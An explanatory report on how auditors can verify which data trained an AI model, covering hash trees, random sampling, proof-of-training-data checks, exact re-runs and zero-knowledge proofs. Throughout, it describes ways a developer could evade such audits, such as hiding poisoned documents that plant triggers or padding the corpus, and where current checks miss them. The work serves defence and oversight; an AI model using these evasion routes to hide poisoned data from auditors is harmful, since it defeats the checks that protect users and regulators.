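A hash function turns any file into a short string of digits that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and for a good hash function nobody knows how to find two files with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint of a corpus without revealing its contents.

If the developer hashed the corpus as a single file, the auditor would need the whole corpus to check the hash. With a hash tree, the auditor can check one document at a time. Suppose the corpus has four documents, d₁ to d₄, and H is the hash function.

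1. Before training, the developer hashes each document: h₁ = H(d₁), and so on up to h₄.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair: h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).
3. It hashes those two together to get the root, H(h₁₂, h₃₄), and publishes the root and the number of documents.
4. Afterwards, a random number selects a document, say d₃.
5. The developer hands over d₃ and two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂.
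6. The auditor hashes d₃, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the final hash equals the published root, d₃ really is the third document in the fingerprinted corpus.

If the developer had corrected a dangerous dose in d₃ after publishing the root, the last step would give a different hash. Doubling the corpus adds one hash to each check, so checking one document in a corpus with Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents would take 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

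*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a tree of this kind for a labelled dataset, with the root in a public log that nobody can edit later. Each document's hash covers its label, so changing a label changes the root. The developer of a text corpus could likewise have each hash cover the document's source, stratum and number of repetitions in training. The developer should also add a secret random string to each document before hashing, so that an auditor can't guess the text of a short neighbouring document and confirm the guess from its hash.

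The random number has to be drawn after the root is fixed, because a developer who knew it earlier could put harmless documents in the selected positions. It should come from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery draw. A published program can then turn the number into a list of positions that anyone can check.

The developer must produce every selected document. Suppose it hands over 980 of 1,000 and says it has lost the rest, and the auditor finds the dangerous dose in 40 of those supplied. The missing 20 could all contain it too, so the share in the selected sample is between 4% and 6%.

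These checks don't show whether the developer trained the model on the fingerprinted corpus. The developer could have removed 250 poisoned documents before computing the root and trained on them anyway. It could also have padded the corpus with harmless documents that it never used, and doubling the corpus this way would halve the share of documents with the dangerous dose. Membership tests are too weak to confirm the use of most individual documents, and the auditor can't run them on documents that the developer left out.

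### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) first defined this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They call a solution a "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure by which a developer can show an auditor which data produced a given set of weights. The developer hands over a training record containing the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at regular intervals). The auditor could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them together, so the paper proposes checks that need less computation.

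The first check requires the developer to derive the random seed from the hashes of all the documents. Software uses this number to compute the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so altering one document changes both. This makes it extremely hard to work backwards from a finished model and invent a harmless dataset that would have led to the same weights.

The auditor can also re-run a segment of the training by loading one checkpoint, training on the data that the record lists next, and comparing the result with the following checkpoint. The comparison must allow for small differences because rounding varies between machines. Re-running takes a lot of compute, so it is practical for only a few segments.

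The remaining check uses memorisation. Just after training on a document, a model predicts it unusually well, and then the effect fades. The auditor tests 1% of each segment's documents and checks whether predictions improve most at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. This takes about 1.3% as much computing as the training, little enough to check every segment. Unlike in an ordinary membership test, the auditor can compare the model before and after training on the document.

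Choi and colleagues tried the checks on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They also found the memorisation pattern in Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. They then simulated several kinds of fraud:

- **Joining two training runs.** The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data.
- **Inventing checkpoints to hide the jump.** The invented checkpoints lacked the memorisation pattern.
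- **Claiming data that the model never saw.** The memorisation check could distinguish an honest segment from one in which the developer had skipped 5% of the data.
- **Adding undeclared data.** When they added computer code equal to 5% of one segment, the memorisation check found nothing, because an auditor cannot test unknown documents. An unusually large change in the weights pointed to the segment, and re-running it confirmed the fraud.

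Padding is therefore easier to detect than omission, but a developer would hide poisoned documents by omitting them. The undeclared code in the last experiment made up about 0.3% of the whole run, while the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest run made up 0.00016%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions, so it can't yet detect copyright violations or planted triggers.

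Choosing segments at random, like choosing documents at random, can easily miss a small amount of undeclared data. If the record has 1,000 segments and the auditor re-runs ten, the auditor will almost certainly detect undeclared data that is in half of the segments, but has a 99% chance of missing undeclared data that is in only one.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the data do not exist in advance. The auditor needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the training, and has to see the data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

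### Exact re-runs

If the auditor has to tolerate rounding differences, the effect of a small addition to the data might pass as one of them. Some newer systems remove these differences by fixing the order of every arithmetic operation. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, presents a model for which anyone can repeat any training step on a single ordinary machine and get exactly the same bits. Gensyn published all the data, so it had no private corpus to protect. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact re-runs of all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it evaluated, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. With exact re-runs, even one undeclared document should produce a mismatch, but only if the auditor re-runs the segment of training that used it.

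In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) keep a tolerance but measure it in advance on different machines. Their system is for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider publishes a hash tree of its checkpoints, and a random draw then decides which segments a committee re-runs. A provider caught cheating loses a deposit, so the committee does not have to check everything. In one test, the system added 14.3% to the computation required. They also designed an attack that stayed within the limits of the checks. It got past each of three earlier methods, including one for proof of training data, in at least one setting, but never past their own. The system requires an honest majority on the committee and does not keep the data private in a dispute.

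### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result without revealing the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs for both the training and the audit. The developer publishes a hash of every training example, and a public random number sets the order of the examples. The developer proves that it updated the weights correctly at every training step, then publishes a hash of the final weights. An auditor can then propose any query about the data or the model, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it ran the query on the data or weights that match the published hashes. For remote queries, the auditor would no longer have to trust that the developer had used the promised data.

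In one test, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues checked 1,020 images of flowers for similarity to a copyright holder's work, which cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. At that price, checking 3.87 billion documents would cost about $390 million. Sampling makes proofs much cheaper. Estimating an item's rank in a film recommendation system to within 5 percentage points took a sample of 600 items and cost 42 cents.

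The proofs do not show that the data are harmless, so a developer could produce a valid proof that it trained on poisoned documents. They also reveal the model's design and, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

The greatest obstacle is the amount of computation that zero-knowledge proofs of training require. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) produced a proof of training for a logistic regression model. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached models with 13 billion weights, but only for low-rank fine-tuning. Other systems prove only a result about the finished model. *FairZK* (2025) proves a result about fairness, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves results on tests that the auditor chooses after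 the developer has fingerprinted the weights. The table also includes Kaizen, a 2024 system whose computing requirements Liang and colleagues report.

| System | What the developer proves | Weights in the largest model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Whole training run | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, after about an hour of preparation |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Each training step | 3.5 million | Up to 5.5 minutes per image |
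| Kaizen | Each training step | 10 million | 15 minutes per step |
| Liao and colleagues | Each fine-tuning step | 13 billion | Up to 13 minutes per example |
| *FairZK* | Fairness of the finished model | 47 million | 6 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | Test result of the finished model | 13 billion | 2 minutes for 512 tokens |

Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving 18,000 steps would take about six months, even for a network with a twelfth of GPT-2's weights. Liao and colleagues' method would need about nine days on one machine for 1,000 fine-tuning examples, which may be acceptable for a small collection. Liang and colleagues' figure is the sum of separate timings for the main operations, not the time for one complete proof. Their method can verify how often a model gives the dangerous dose, but it provides no evidence about the corpus.

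Methods that need less computation offer weaker assurance. In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) link a model to an authorised dataset without proving every training step. They describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model was trained on the dataset, which would not rule out training on other data as well. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims to also prove that a developer did not use certain data.

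Secure hardware could record hashes of the data during training, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as still needing research and development. For large computing clusters, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) aims to check that only 90% of a leading model's training data complies with a rule, because a developer could break the rule with a small amount of computing elsewhere. The remaining 10% could easily include a few hundred poisoned documents.

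### Synthetic replicas

The documents in a synthetic replica are artificial and don't appear in the corpus's hash tree, so an auditor cannot check them against its fingerprint and has to verify how the developer generated them. The developer should publish a hash of the generating program along with the root hash of the corpus, and the program's seed should be set by a random number drawn after publication. Otherwise, the developer could run the program 100 times and hand over the version with the fewest dangerous doses. The auditor also needs to read the program, in case it filters out every post about doses.

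Someone then has to confirm that this program produced the replica from the fingerprinted corpus. The simplest solution is for a trusted party to run the program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative, a secure processor that runs a program and certifies that it produced a given output from a given input. The paper warns that attackers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware.

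A zero-knowledge proof could provide the same assurance in theory, since Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' method allows any computable query. In practice, Liang and colleagues cite a system that took about 100 hours to prove differentially private training for a model with 41,000 weights, while text generators have billions. Even a perfect proof would show only that the program ran as written, so if the program loses rare facts, the verified replica will lack them too.

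### Who should draw the sample

The developer, the auditor or a regulator could draw the sample, and each arrangement exposes the corpus to different people.

| Who draws the sample | What they need to see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, using a public random number | Nothing new; the auditor sees the root, the selected documents and a few hashes | The model may have learned from a different corpus |
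| Auditor, on the developer's premises | The full list of documents and the place where the developer stores them | The same, and more people can see private text |
| Regulator | The whole corpus and, ideally, the training record | The regulator needs expertise, computing power and strong security |

The developer should not draw the sample alone unless there is a fingerprint of the data. With a fingerprint, anyone can check the selection, so it hardly matters who draws the sample. Linking the fingerprint to the model is harder, because it requires the training record and therefore much more access than most auditors get.

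Lafargue and colleagues describe a similar division of work, in which the auditor sees only a subset of the data and a supervisory authority with the full dataset can check whether that subset is representative. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that both sides will often agree on a trusted third party, because it would see trade secrets and need rare expertise. A regulator with legal powers does not need the developer's agreement but still needs the expertise.

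The regulator could re-run parts of the training and confirm that the record matches the published root. University groups and charities could then check their own random samples against the same root without seeing the rest of the corpus. If no regulator has re-run any of the training, these groups can verify that the developer selected the documents fairly, but they have to rely on the developer's claim that the model was trained on them.
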